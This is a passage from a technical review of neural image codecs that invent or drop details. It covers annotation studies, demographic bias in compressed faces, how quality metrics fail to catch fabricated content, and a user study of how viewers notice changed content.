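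A fairer comparison is between that squared-error codec and CDC at the low setting, because the assistants saw both on the same half of the collection and their average bitrates were almost equal. The rates were also close, at 47.4% and 49.4%. STF, also trained on squared error, reached 62.8% on the other half at a similar bitrate. These figures weaken the claim that training on pixel error protects meaning. A non-generative decoder can also lose a small object without a trace, as happens when the cross averages away into the sky.

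Even this comparison is limited, because the squared-error codec's bitrate varied much more from picture to picture than CDC's. The decision tree also excludes expected damage, which may favour codecs that blur or break down visibly. JPEG AI's figures come from a version of its reference software that predates the published standard, with all optional tools switched off to make the output repeatable. Hofer and Böhme did not find different distortions when they checked a newer version in the same configuration, but they did not test the codec as a phone might run it.

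Hofer and Böhme removed scenes without meaningful details, partly to keep the work interesting for the assistants, and this raised all the rates. If none of the removed pictures would have had a miscompression, the rates for the whole collection would be about 38% and 12% instead of 60% and 18%. The assistants were also told to annotate whenever they were unsure, which probably raised the counts too.

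The assistants also often disagreed. To measure this, Hofer and Böhme gave all three the same 50 reconstructions and calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often pairs of annotators disagree, and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree by chance. Alpha is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance agreement. All three annotators found at least one miscompression in 24% of the pictures, all three found none in 34%, and they split two to one on the remaining 42%. In a two-to-one split, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so $D_o$ is 0.42 × 2/3 = 0.28. $D_e$ is about 0.50, so alpha is about 0.44, close to the published 0.43. When Hofer and Böhme divided the pictures into tiles to check whether the annotators had marked the same places, alpha ranged from 0.29 to 0.48.

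The headline rate therefore depends on how many people have to agree. At least one assistant found a miscompression in 66% of those 50 pictures, at least two did in 48%, and all three did in 24%. For the rest of the dataset, each reconstruction had only one annotator.

The drop between the two settings is harder to dismiss because it appears for every codec, and the assistants applied the same rules to both settings. Larger files clearly help, but they don't guarantee an error-free picture. JPEG AI can assign extra bits to chosen regions, and Hofer and Böhme propose testing whether this prevents miscompressions.

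### Faces that lose their features

Individual annotations do not show whether a codec's errors affect some people more than others. Researchers had found that networks that enlarge or clean up damaged photographs often made African-American faces look more Caucasian, while largely preserving the features of Caucasian faces. *Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether codecs have the same fault.

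Qiu and colleagues trained nine codecs on 64 by 64 pixel images of faces. Five were conventional learned codecs without generative decoders, one was HiFiC, and three were versions of CDC. The test faces came from Racial Faces in the Wild, which has four groups labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They then trained separate classifiers to recognise skin type, eye type, hair type, hair colour, lip type and nose type.

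Each classifier learned from uncompressed faces and then labelled the reconstructions. If a codec preserves a feature equally well for everyone, the classifier's accuracy should be similar for all groups. Qiu and colleagues define bias as the largest gap:

$$\text{Bias} = \max_{a,b}\left[\text{Acc}(a) - \text{Acc}(b)\right]$$

where $a$ and $b$ are any two groups. An accuracy of 90% for one group and 60% for another would give a bias of 30 percentage points. For skin, they treated all types that made up at least 5% of a group as one class. A shift between two common skin types therefore did not count as an error, but a shift to one that was rare in that group did.

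As files shrank, skin-type accuracy fell sharply for African faces and stayed fairly stable for the other groups. The reconstructed faces looked lighter. Eye-type accuracy fell most for Asian faces. PSNR and SSIM (the single-scale version of MS-SSIM) were almost identical for all four groups, and LPIPS was only slightly worse for African faces.

PSNR can miss a change like this. If a codec lightens every pixel of a face by 15 levels, the mean squared error is 225 and the PSNR is 24.6 dB. Grain with a standard deviation of 15 gives the same score but leaves the average skin tone unchanged.

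Bias varied with the type of decoder, but not consistently. The diffusion codecs had the largest bias for skin type and HiFiC the smallest, while the order was reversed for eye type. Reconstructions with better FID also tended to have less bias at rates above 0.1 bits per pixel, but the relationship was erratic below that. Even above 0.1, we cannot conclude that realism protects these features, because larger files can improve both FID and bias.

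Classifiers make mistakes, so Qiu and colleagues asked people to label skin type in some of the originals and in reconstructions. The reconstructions came from a codec without a generative decoder, at about 0.02 bits per pixel. For African faces, people's accuracy in identifying the original skin type fell by 32%, and the classifier's fell further. When the researchers blurred uncompressed photographs, the classifier assigned a much lighter skin type to more than 30% of the African faces, but to no more than 6% of faces in the other groups. Some of the measured bias therefore came from the classifier, but the human labels confirm that the codec also changed the faces.

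The training images are part of the cause. In CelebA, the main training set, more than 70% of the faces are white. If the compressed file does not determine the skin tone, a decoder that minimises squared error will tend towards the tones it has seen most often. Training on racially balanced sets did not reliably fix this. FaceARG reduced the bias at intermediate bitrates, but FairFace did not reduce it and sometimes made it worse.

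Training only on African faces did not remove the bias either, possibly because one skin type was more common than another within that group. The reconstructions improved when Qiu and colleagues trained a codec only on faces with the darkest of the six skin types, but the classifier still assigned 30% of those faces to a much lighter type.

The study shows that a codec can change a feature far more in one group than in others while its fidelity scores for those groups remain nearly equal. The conditions were extreme, since at 0.02 bits per pixel a face of 64 by 64 pixels takes up about 82 bits, or ten bytes. The study does not establish how often a codec would lighten someone's skin in an ordinary photograph at 0.25 bits per pixel, though SCLIC includes an example of altered skin tone from JPEG AI at about that rate.

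### A more reassuring result from scientific images

Cardenuto, Krinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of Neural Compression to Scientific Images*, tested whether neural compression would make research images less useful. They ran the compressed images through software that answers questions about an image's content and software that looks for copy-move forgery, in which someone copies part of an image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image.

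Neural compression did not significantly reduce performance on either task. It also preserved content and forensic traces better than JPEG did at similar bitrates, even under strong compression. Cardenuto and colleagues concluded that it may be a viable alternative to conventional lossy compression for scientific images.

The comparison with JPEG is a serious point in favour of neural codecs. A neural codec can introduce some false details and still preserve more of the content than JPEG at the same file size, because JPEG may destroy so much. SCLIC contains no conventionally compressed pictures, so it cannot show whether switching from JPEG would lose more information or less.

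The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A question-answering test detects a false detail only if a question depends on it. If a codec changes one label on a chart and the question concerns the tallest bar, the answer will still be correct. A forgery detector looks for duplicated regions, which can remain recognisable even if their contents no longer match the source. Average accuracy on such tasks can therefore stay high while individual pictures contain false details.

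Results also depend on the type of evidence. Hofer reports that when Bergmann and colleagues tested compressed pictures as forensic evidence, they found tattoos and clothing with altered colours and missing or invented details. Both the training loss and the network's design influenced the errors. Other studies that Hofer cites found that detectors of AI-generated images tend to mistake genuine photographs for fakes after neural compression, because the codecs leave traces like those of image generators. A photograph may therefore lose its value as evidence even if its content is accurate.

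### The objection that meaning is subjective

Unlike PSNR, a judgement about meaning depends on the observer's experience, language and culture. Hofer and Böhme accept this in *When the Codec Hallucinates* (2026). One of their examples is a view of Paris in which people on the grass disappear, and they acknowledge that they don't fully agree on how unexpected or how serious that loss is.

Their training material contains other debatable decisions. The assistants learned to annotate a missing birthmark, because birthmarks can identify people, but not a change in lip colour, although the notes recognise that it might indicate illness. A doctor could reasonably choose to annotate the lip colour. Hofer and Böhme also concede that their assistants may have missed changes that only a specialist would recognise, for example in pictures of plants or animals.

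Hofer and Böhme reply that several observers can reach a shared judgement even when no single one is authoritative. In a laboratory study, 115 people new to neural compression rated miscompressed pictures as more likely to cause misunderstandings than other versions of the same scenes. Hofer and Böhme also point out that alpha values below 0.5 are common when people label meaning in text, and that in small groups a single dissenter lowers alpha sharply. They regard the dependence on culture as useful because it ties the definition to what matters to the people who use the pictures, such as a cross on a church tower, which matters because people know what it stands for.

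Using an objective formula still involves choosing what matters. PSNR weights every pixel equally, which few people would accept for an invoice or a number plate.

Some judgements of meaning are also less subjective than others. People may disagree about whether a darker tree or a missing antenna matters, but they will normally agree that 2264 and 2254 are different numbers. The case for checking meaning directly is therefore strongest for the changes that the SYMBOL flag covers, and weaker for mood, texture and background detail.

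SCLIC cannot yet show what share of miscompressions belongs to the clear-cut group. Its annotations record where each miscompression is and which codec produced it, but not its category in the taxonomy, whether it altered a symbol, or whether an object appeared, disappeared or changed. The number of fabrications among the 18,019 annotations is therefore unknown.

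## Do the scores rise when a codec invents detail?

The claim that a metric rewards fabrication can mean three things:

1. The metric ignores whether detail is true, so a sharp 8 and an equally sharp 6 get the same score.
2. The metric gives false sharp detail a better score than honest blur.
3. The metric gives false detail a better score than true detail.

A metric that scored false detail above true detail would be the most harmful, because a codec could then raise its score by replacing correct digits with wrong ones. But a metric that scores the two equally can still encourage fabrication, because developers compare codecs by file size at equal score. A codec needs bits to send the real digit but none to invent one, so a codec that invents digits can reach the same score with a smaller file and rank higher.

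| Score | Ignores whether detail is true | Scores false sharp detail above blur | Scores false detail above an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | No, but a small false detail hardly lowers it | Not on average, though it happens in single pictures | Never |
| LPIPS | Partly | Usually | Never |
| DISTS | Yes for texture, by design; largely for small objects | Usually | Never |
| No-reference scores | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
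| FID | Yes, if the set as a whole looks the same | Usually | Never, if the sources serve as the real images |

### Why the scores differ

PSNR, LPIPS and DISTS all compare a reconstruction with its source and give their best possible score to an exact copy, so no false detail can score better than an exact copy. But codecs rarely copy detail exactly at low bitrates, and a true detail that is slightly out of place can score worse than a false one. The false digit in the earlier one-megapixel example was wrong at 200 pixels, which gave a PSNR of 41.6 dB. Suppose another codec reproduces the correct 8 slightly too far left, making 300 pixels along the edges of its strokes wrong by the same amount. Its PSNR is 39.8 dB, which ranks it below the codec that produced the false digit.

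On average, a blurry reconstruction scores higher on PSNR than a sharp guess. But in a single picture, the guess may score higher because it happens to be mostly right or because the blur affects a much larger area than the false detail. Much of the evidence on this comes from super-resolution, which enlarges small pictures and, like a codec's decoder, must fill in detail that its input does not determine. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, show an example in which an enlargement that turns a building into a rock formation gets the higher PSNR.

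LPIPS compares feature maps position by position, so a false digit increases the distance. But it averages over the whole picture, and its features carry less information about content than those of newer networks. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* reports a test in which a simple classifier sorted photographs into 1,000 categories using only a network's features. It was right 66% of the time with the features LPIPS uses and 86% with those of DINOv2, a network trained without category labels. Blur weakens the features of every edge and texture, whereas a sharp false texture may activate many of the same features as the true one. LPIPS therefore usually gives a false texture a better score than blur.

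There are exceptions. *Adaptive Fused Prior Transfer for Controllable Generative Image Compression* (2026) notes that LPIPS penalises realistic fine detail that does not line up with the source. *Generative Latent Coding for Ultra-Low Bitrate Image Compression* (2025) shows a reconstruction that clearly looks better than its rival but scores worse on PSNR, MS-SSIM and LPIPS. The researchers therefore concentrated on DISTS, FID and KID. Yang and Mandt also consider PSNR, MS-SSIM and LPIPS poor indicators of quality for highly realistic codecs at very low bitrates. Switching to other scores is reasonable if the aim is a natural-looking picture, but it means that researchers check detail against the source less closely as files shrink and decoders invent more.

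*Comparison of Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (2020) notes that DISTS is designed to check texture less closely. A changed digit also has little effect on the score, because each summary DISTS uses covers the whole picture and the digit occupies only a few of the many positions in it.

No-reference scores are computed without the source image, so they cannot penalise a detail for being false. Ren and colleagues' *Hallucination Score* (2025) argues that such scores fail to detect invented detail when it is well made. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate the outputs of four super-resolution models on about 3,000 test images, from 1 for severe hallucination to 5 for little or none. The ratings had a correlation of −0.23 with MUSIQ, a widely used no-reference score, and the correlation was negative for each of the four models. Pictures with better MUSIQ scores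 therefore tended to contain slightly more invented detail. In a check on 276 pictures, GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average rating from 11 people about as much as individual people's ratings did.

Ryou and colleagues found no such tendency. They had 200 participants rate 540 enlarged pictures, with about 20 ratings per picture, and told them to ignore differences that were only in sharpness or noise. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 means no relation, MUSIQ scored −0.008, DISTS 0.066, LPIPS 0.083 and PSNR 0.162. The two studies give good evidence that these scores barely reflect invented content, and mixed evidence that no-reference scores rise with it.

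A no-reference score can even put an imitation above a real photograph. In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used various losses to train a network to enlarge pictures fourfold, then scored the results with four no-reference metrics. On one metric, LIQE, the real photographs scored 67.5, and six of the 12 versions trained with a discriminator scored slightly higher, at 67.6 to 67.9. The blurry version trained only on absolute pixel error scored much lower, at 54.6. The other three metrics scored the real photographs above all 12 versions.

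FID doesn't change when false details replace true ones, as long as the set of pictures looks the same overall, and a decoder that receives no bits at all can have an excellent FID. FID also penalises blur more heavily than human raters did in the HiFiC study. When the real images are the sources themselves, exact copies score zero, which is the best possible FID. When the real images are other photographs, exact copies no longer score zero, and a set with false details could in principle do better.

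### Inserting known false features

To test a metric on false detail, researchers need to know where that detail is, and labelling it by hand is unreliable. In *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images, and their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues therefore built a system that inserts false features at known places.

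HalluGen starts from a diffusion model that restores damaged images. The main dataset uses brain scans from a high-quality scanner, which the researchers degraded to resemble scans from cheaper, low-field machines. At each denoising step, the model also adjusts the picture to agree with the degraded scan. HalluGen selects one to three square patches, 16 to 24 pixels wide, in areas with plenty of detail, and reverses the adjustment inside them:

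$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t,t) - \lambda_t\nabla\lVert(1-m)\odot(y-\mathcal{A}(\hat{x}_0))\rVert^2 + \gamma_t\nabla\lVert m\odot(y-\mathcal{A}(\hat{x}_0))\rVert^2 + \sigma_t\varepsilon$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $\mu_\theta$ is the model's slightly cleaner version, and $\hat{x}_0$ is its current estimate of the finished picture. The degraded scan is $y$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the process that degraded it. The mask $m$ is 1 inside the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere. The first gradient term pulls the rest of the picture towards the scan, and the second pushes the patches away from it. The last term adds fresh noise. HalluGen turns off the push for the last ten steps so the model can blend the patches in. An automatic check then rejects results that changed too little.

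This produces features that contradict the degraded scan. HalluGen can also produce false features that fit the scan. It keeps the whole picture consistent with the scan while pushing the patches away from the original, in pixel values and in the features another network extracts. A codec's false digit can likewise fit the compressed file, since an 8 and a 6 may fit it equally well.

The false features were convincing. Two experts trying to tell the altered pictures from ordinary restorations were right 50.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues also divided each picture into types of brain tissue and measured how much this division overlapped with the true one inside the patches. The overlap was 0.86 for ordinary restorations and about 0.36 for the altered pictures, but FID rose only from 0.32 to between 0.36 and 0.43, depending on the network used to compute it. In a cruder test, they rotated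 patches at random. The overlap fell to 0.39 and FID stayed at 0.32, even though the rotated patches left artefacts.

They also report that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS gave better scores to hallucinated outputs than to slightly blurred pictures with the correct content. The examples were photographs of industrial parts and scans of brain tumours. The false features came from existing diffusion models for restoration, not from codecs or HalluGen.

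The larger benchmark on brain scans gives more detailed results. In the table, "detection" is the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen hallucinated picture worse than one without hallucinations, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Blur contest" is roughly the share of comparisons that the correct picture won as Kim and colleagues blurred it more and more. The last column covers 300 outputs of existing restoration networks, which Kim and colleagues labelled by hand.

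| Score | Detection, feature contradicts scan | Detection, feature fits scan | Blur contest, feature contradicts scan | Blur contest, feature fits scan | Detection, real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| DISTS | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

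LPIPS and DISTS barely detected the inserted features, and they usually gave the false picture the better score once the correct one was blurred. PSNR did better than the individual examples suggest. It gave the correct picture the better score in about three quarters of comparisons when the false feature contradicted the scan, and in about half when the feature was consistent with it. On the real outputs, LPIPS and DISTS fell slightly below 0.5, so they tended to give hallucinated pictures the better score.

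The MS-SSIM result for features that fit the scan is hard to interpret. A detection figure of 0.21 would mean that MS-SSIM scored the altered picture higher about four times in five, yet the average difference between the two groups' scores in the same benchmark is very small.

These figures may not carry over to codecs. LPIPS and DISTS rely on networks trained on ordinary photographs, so they may do better on the pictures codecs usually compress than on brain scans. The comparison with blur also includes every strength of blur the researchers tried, and a viewer might reasonably reject the blurriest pictures too.

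### Higher quality, less predictable errors

There is a theoretical reason to expect realism and invention to increase together. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, analyse how predictable a restoration method's errors are. They measure uncertainty by entropy power, which describes how widely a random quantity is spread and equals the variance if it follows a bell curve. The information lost in the damage sets a minimum, the inherent uncertainty:

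$$U_0 = \frac{\exp(2H/d)}{2\pi e}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the source given the damaged picture $Y$ (or, for a codec, given the file), and $d$ is the number of values in the picture.

Cohen and colleagues then work out the least uncertainty possible if a method's outputs for each $Y$ must stay within a divergence $P$ of the real images that fit it. For a measure called Rényi divergence, they prove that this is at least $\eta(P)$ times the inherent uncertainty, where

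$$\eta(P) = 2e^{2P/d} - \sqrt{\left(2e^{2P/d}-1\right)^2-1}$$

The factor $\eta$ is close to 1 when realism is poor and exactly 2 when it is perfect. For a single number ($d=1$), it is 1.25 at $P=0.22$, 1.5 at $P=0.06$ and 2 at $P=0$, so the last small gain in realism adds the most uncertainty. The factor reaches 2 because the spread of a randomly drawn output adds to the spread of the source, which also causes the factor of two in squared error.

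The theorem shows that the randomness needed for perfect realism makes errors harder to predict, but it does not measure how many details are false. A decoder that always draws a 6 for a particular file adds no uncertainty in this sense, even if half the sources with that file showed an 8, because shifting every candidate by the same fixed picture does not change how widely they are spread.

Cohen and colleagues compared methods that enlarge pictures fourfold or fill in missing regions, measuring quality with three no-reference scores. No method combined low uncertainty with high quality, and near the limit small gains in quality came with large increases in uncertainty. Because entropy is very hard to estimate for whole pictures, they used an upper bound calculated from the covariance of the errors. Squared error also depends on that covariance, which probably explains part of the close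 relationship they found between uncertainty and distortion.

The experiments are consistent with the view that sharp guesses score better than blur on no-reference metrics. They do not test whether a wrong guess scores better than a right one.

### Training on a learned metric

A metric that judges finished pictures fairly well can still fail as a training target. Training keeps adjusting the network to improve the score, so it can expose errors in the metric that ordinary pictures rarely reveal. *E-LPIPS* (2019) calls this situation potentially adversarial and says training may produce nonsensical results. The researchers trained networks to remove noise from photographs and enlarge them, and some of those trained with LPIPS got stuck in strange solutions. This never happened with their own version of the metric, which randomly transforms the pictures before comparing them.

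*HQ-VAE* (2024) reports that replacing squared error with LPIPS in the loss of an image-coding network introduced artefacts into its pictures. The researchers suspected the max-pooling layers in LPIPS's network, which keep only the largest value in each small block, so a decoder could change the other values without affecting the score. Padding and trimming both pictures before the comparison reduced the artefacts.

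In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that metrics that better predict human ratings of picture quality are not always better for training super-resolution networks. They built six metrics that work like DISTS but use different networks, one of them with random weights. The random one was the worst at predicting human ratings. Yet a super-resolution network trained on it alone averaged 58.0 on the four no-reference metrics, compared with 54.4 for a metric based on a standard classification network and 42.0 for one based on CLIP. Training on absolute pixel error alone gave 52.0, which was better than training on the CLIP-based metric. Adding a discriminator reduced the checkerboard patterns that perceptual losses often caused, and it raised the average score to about 62 for most of the training metrics.

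*Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* extends this evidence to an existing codec, AEIC-ME, by retraining its decoder on one loss at a time. Squared error led to blur and LPIPS to structured artefacts, while a loss based on CLIP preserved more recognisable content. The researchers also compared the directions in which different losses would change the decoder's features. The directions for squared error and LPIPS rarely conflicted with each other, but both were almost unrelated to those for five measures of semantic similarity, and opposed them more often at the lower of two bitrates. Improving LPIPS may therefore do little to preserve what the picture shows.

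Most of these experiments produced visible artefacts rather than plausible fabrication. A discriminator penalises such artefacts because they look unnatural, but removing them does not make the remaining detail accurate. None of the experiments counted false objects or digits. They show that training can exploit a metric's errors, but not how often this produces convincing false detail.

### Sixteen bits per picture

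The clearest measurement of how little fabrication affects quality scores comes from RAE-CoD, a codec introduced in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*. When files become so small that other generative codecs produce malformed objects, RAE-CoD still produces natural scenes, but they have less and less to do with the source. Its diffusion model generates features like those that DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, extracts from photographs, and another network turns them into pixels.

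For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the smallest file is 16 bits, or 0.000244 bits per pixel. It holds one of 16 codes at each of four positions, so every photograph must be compressed to one of only 65,536 possible files. Decoding the same file with different random noise can also produce pictures with different objects or layouts.

The researchers wanted to separate how good a picture looks from how well it matches its source. They used one vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, in three separate steps:

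1. The model sees only the source. It lists up to 12 distinct items, such as objects, actions, spatial relations and meaningful text, and gives each an importance from 1 to 5.
2. The model sees only the reconstruction, without the codec's name or the file size. It lists the items there, gives each an importance, and states from 0 to 100 how confidently it can identify each one. It also rates each item out of ten for clarity, structure, naturalness and freedom from artefacts.
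3. The model sees only the two written lists. It rates how similar the two scenes are overall, and how well each item on one list matches something on the other.

Recognisability is the average confidence from the second step, weighted by importance. Quality is the weighted average of

$$q = 10\left(0.3\,q_{\text{clarity}} + 0.3\,q_{\text{structure}} + 0.2\,q_{\text{naturalness}} + 0.2\,q_{\text{artefacts}}\right)$$

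where a high $q_{\text{artefacts}}$ means few artefacts. The researchers rescale both scores for every picture, so that the source gets 100 and a JPEG of the lowest quality gets 0, and cut off anything outside that range.

Consistency uses the matches from the third step. Semantic recall $\rho$ is the share of the source's content that survives, and semantic precision $\pi$ is the share of the reconstruction's content that was in the source:

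$$\rho = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, s(r,C)}{\sum_r w_r}, \qquad \pi = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, s(c,R)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

$R$ and $C$ are the lists for the source and the reconstruction, $w$ is an item's importance, and $s$ is its match with the other list, from 0 to 100. An omission lowers recall and a fabrication lowers precision. The final score combines them with the overall similarity $G$:

$$F = \frac{2\rho\pi}{\rho+\pi}, \qquad SC = 0.4\,G + 0.6\,F$$

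In one example, the source shows a living room with striped seats, a glass coffee table, a red patterned rug, a television, and a side table with a lamp. The 16-bit reconstruction shows a tidy living room or studio flat with a dark coffee table, a futon, a refrigerator, a tall cabinet and a floor lamp. The model gave the pair an overall similarity of 20, a recall of 31.852 and a precision of 30. Then

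$$F = \frac{2\times 31.852\times 30}{31.852+30} = 30.898, \qquad SC = 0.4\times 20 + 0.6\times 30.898 = 26.539$$

A larger file for the same photograph, at about 541 bits, kept the main furniture and the layout and had a consistency of 70.2.

Across 30,000 photographs from MS-COCO, consistency fell from 61.5 to 17.2 as the files shrank to 16 bits, but recognisability stayed between 86.7 and 87.2 and quality between 69.2 and 70.7. A developer who looked only at those last two scores would conclude that most of the bits were unnecessary.

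The average scores did not rise as the codec invented more, so they neither penalised nor rewarded fabrication. The living room image is more troubling. Before rescaling, the model gave the source photograph 53.8 for quality, the 541-bit version 60.1, and the 16-bit version, which showed the wrong furniture, 67.4. Capping the scores at the source's level gave both reconstructions 100, which hid the fact that they had outscored the real photograph.

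The fall in consistency reflects both omission and fabrication, and telling them apart would require separate precision and recall figures at each file size. A score of 17.2 may also not be much better than chance, since two unrelated photographs may both contain a wall, a window or a person.

All these scores come from a single judge, and the researchers regard them as a large-scale diagnostic that does not replace human evaluation. The pictures are also small, and a photograph reduced to 256 by 256 pixels may have lost its fine print before any codec compresses it.

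The limit of 12 items per source matters most for the false 6 on the camera lens. A busy photograph contains far more than 12 things, so a digit in the background may not be listed. A general item such as "numbers on a lens" would still match perfectly after the 8 changed to a 6. Even if the model listed the digit separately, with an importance of 2 out of a total of 36 on each list, and found no match for it at all, the consistency score would still be 96.7 if everything else matched.

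## Do viewers notice that the content has changed?

In their 2026 laboratory study, Hofer and Böhme showed 115 people the camera lens with the engraved 8 next to the reconstruction with the 6, and 97.4% reported seeing a difference. But these participants had the source for comparison, saw an enlarged crop around the digit, and were told on screen that the two versions were not identical. People who receive a compressed photograph usually have none of these advantages.

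### The laboratory study

Participants imagined that they had posted a photograph on social media and that another person had later found it on a different platform. They saw the original on the left of the screen and the received version on the right, each 13.5 cm wide, and could take as long as they wanted. Participants who saw no difference moved on to the next pair. Those who saw one rated three things on a six-point scale from "certainly not" (1) to "certainly" (6): whether the differences could cause a misunderstanding between the two people, whether they came from intentional editing, and whether they came from uncontrolled distortion such as compression.

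Each participant saw 12 pairs. Six contained miscompressions, three were ordinary JPEGs, and two came from neural codecs that had not changed the meaning of the scene. The other pair was an attention check with two identical pictures, and only six people claimed to see a difference. Hofer and Böhme used 36 pairs from 19 scenes in total and divided the participants into four groups that saw different versions of the scenes, so that nobody saw the same scene twice.

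Some people give higher ratings than others, and some scenes worry people more than others. To allow for both, Hofer and Böhme fitted a regression, shown here in its basic form:

$$y_{ik} = b_0 + b\,x_k + d_i + s_j + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

$y_{ik}$ is participant $i$'s rating of pair $k$, which shows scene $j$, and $x_k$ is 1 for a miscompression and 0 for any other pair. The subject effect $d_i$ accounts for a participant's tendency to rate high or low, the scene effect $s_j$ accounts for what all versions of a scene share, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the residual. The coefficient $b$ therefore estimates how much higher people rated a miscompression than other versions of the same scene. Hofer and Böhme then repeated the calculation with $x_k$ marking the JPEG pairs instead.

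| Rating | Effect of a miscompression | Effect of JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of misunderstanding | +0.98 | −1.03 |
| Intentional editing | +0.99 | −1.11 |
| Uncontrolled distortion | −0.71 | +0.79 |

The effects are measured in steps on the six-point scale, and all six are statistically significant (p < 0.001). The effect of a miscompression on misunderstandings is 0.86 standard deviations of the adjusted ratings, which is conventionally considered large. But miscompression explained only about 11% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 35% for differences between scenes and between participants.

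The ratings themselves were more moderate than these effects may suggest. Simple averages of the published figures for each picture give the following:

| Type of picture | Saw a difference | Misunderstanding | Editing | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscompressed (18) | 94% | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Neural codec, meaning unchanged (8) | 90% | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| JPEG (9) | 74% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.7 |

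The middle of the scale is 3.5, so participants on average considered a misunderstanding only slightly more likely than not. They also found distortion a more likely explanation than editing for most miscompressions. Editing had the higher average rating for only four of the 18: a bag, a man in a suit, some jewellery and a tattoo. The introduction may have contributed to this by presenting the study as one about distortions that occur when people send images over the internet.

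The individual scenes suggest that participants were reacting to the changed content rather than to the absence of familiar JPEG artefacts. The miscompressed pictures scored higher for risk of misunderstanding by an average of 0.89 in the seven scenes that also had a JPEG version, and by 0.85 in the seven that had a harmless neural version instead. However, the harmless versions usually came from larger files, so better overall quality may explain part of the 0.85 gap.

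The JPEGs had the advantage of larger files, at 0.61 to 1.35 bits per pixel compared with 0.08 to 0.47 for the miscompressed pictures. The study therefore does not show that JPEG would cause fewer misunderstandings at the same file size.

### Results for each picture

The table lists every miscompression, with the other version of the same scene where there was one. Two scenes had two different miscompressions each.

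| Change | Saw a difference | Risk of misunderstanding | Other version of the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescent-moon tattoo became a full moon | 100% | 5.0 | Neural: 96.4%, 4.1 |
| Man in a suit lost his hand and facial features | 100% | 4.5 | Neural: 96.8%, 3.8 |
| Arrow-shaped traffic light became round; "no cars" sign became "no cameras" | 100% and 83.9% | 4.5 and 4.0 | Neural: 87.1%, 2.9 |
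| Thumb ring and pendant vanished | 93.5% | 4.2 | Neural: 100%, 3.5 |
| Smartwatch looked switched off; smartwatch looked broken | 100% and 96.8% | 3.9 and 4.3 | JPEG: 93.5%, 2.8 |
| House in a rock lost its door, windows and roof | 92.9% | 4.1 | JPEG: 88.0%, 2.5 |
| Purple bag turned blue | 98.3% | 4.0 | None |
| Van's brake lights went dark | 90.3% | 3.8 | JPEG: 90.3%, 3.6 |
| Cross on a church became a star | 92.9% | 3.6 | Neural: 61.3%, 2.3 |
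| Person leaning out of a train lost their head | 100% | 3.5 | JPEG: 80.6%, 2.6 |
| 8 on the camera lens became a 6 | 97.4% | 3.3 | None |
| Colour like paint appeared on the Burj Khalifa | 96.8% | 3.2 | Neural: 88.0%, 2.2 |
| People vanished from the grass in Paris | 85.7% | 3.1 | JPEG: 44.0%, 2.1 |
| Red wind sock vanished | 100% | 3.1 | Neural: 100%, 3.1 |
| Beaded bracelet looked knotted | 100% | 2.9 | JPEG: 54.8%, 1.7 |
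| Open window shades looked closed | 64.5% | 2.4 | JPEG: 75.0%, 2.4 |

For most pairs, participants who found a difference needed less than 50 seconds. Median response times were shortest for the tattoo and longest for the JPEG of Paris. Responses to the camera lens were also slow, partly because it came first, when participants were still getting used to the task. Participants who saw no difference in the Paris scene answered much sooner than those who saw one, which suggests that they stopped looking too early. Raters in preference studies of codecs have typically spent eight to ten seconds on each choice, so they may miss changes of this kind more often.

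The false digit was easy to notice, but participants rated it slightly unlikely to cause misunderstanding (3.3 on average). They mostly attributed the change to distortion (4.6), not editing (2.7). They may have thought that a number on a lens didn't matter, or they may have noticed something else, such as a loss of sharpness. Hofer and Böhme did not record which differences people saw because they feared that asking for written descriptions would tire the participants.

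The wind sock example has the same uncertainty. The wind sock had disappeared from only one of the two versions, but everyone saw a difference in both and rated the risk equally low. Hofer and Böhme suspect that participants mainly noticed the blur. A detection rate of 97% or 100% therefore means that people saw some difference, but not necessarily the miscompression.

The enlarged pictures also made detection easier. For the lens, participants saw a 256 by 256 pixel crop at twice its normal size. The 64 by 64 pixel area around the digit filled a sixteenth of that crop, compared with 0.15% of the whole photograph.

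### Who gave the ratings

The participants were unpaid computer science students with a median age of 21. Most understood conventional compression well, but only 32% had heard of neural compression. They may recognise JPEG artefacts more easily than the general public, which could exaggerate the contrast between JPEG and miscompressed pictures.

Hofer and Böhme chose the scenes by hand to cover different kinds and degrees of change. They acknowledge that including more scenes like the rock house would have made the average effect much stronger, and including more like the window shades would have made it much weaker. The average increase of 0.98 therefore depends on their selection and does not estimate the effect of a typical miscompression.

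People who saw no difference gave no rating. Excluding the identical pair, participants viewed 1,265 pairs and rated 1,125 (89%). Counting the missing ratings as "certainly not" expecting a misunderstanding would have widened the gap between the two versions of the Paris scene from 1.0 to about 1.3. But someone who does not notice that the people are missing may be the most likely to describe the scene wrongly to others.

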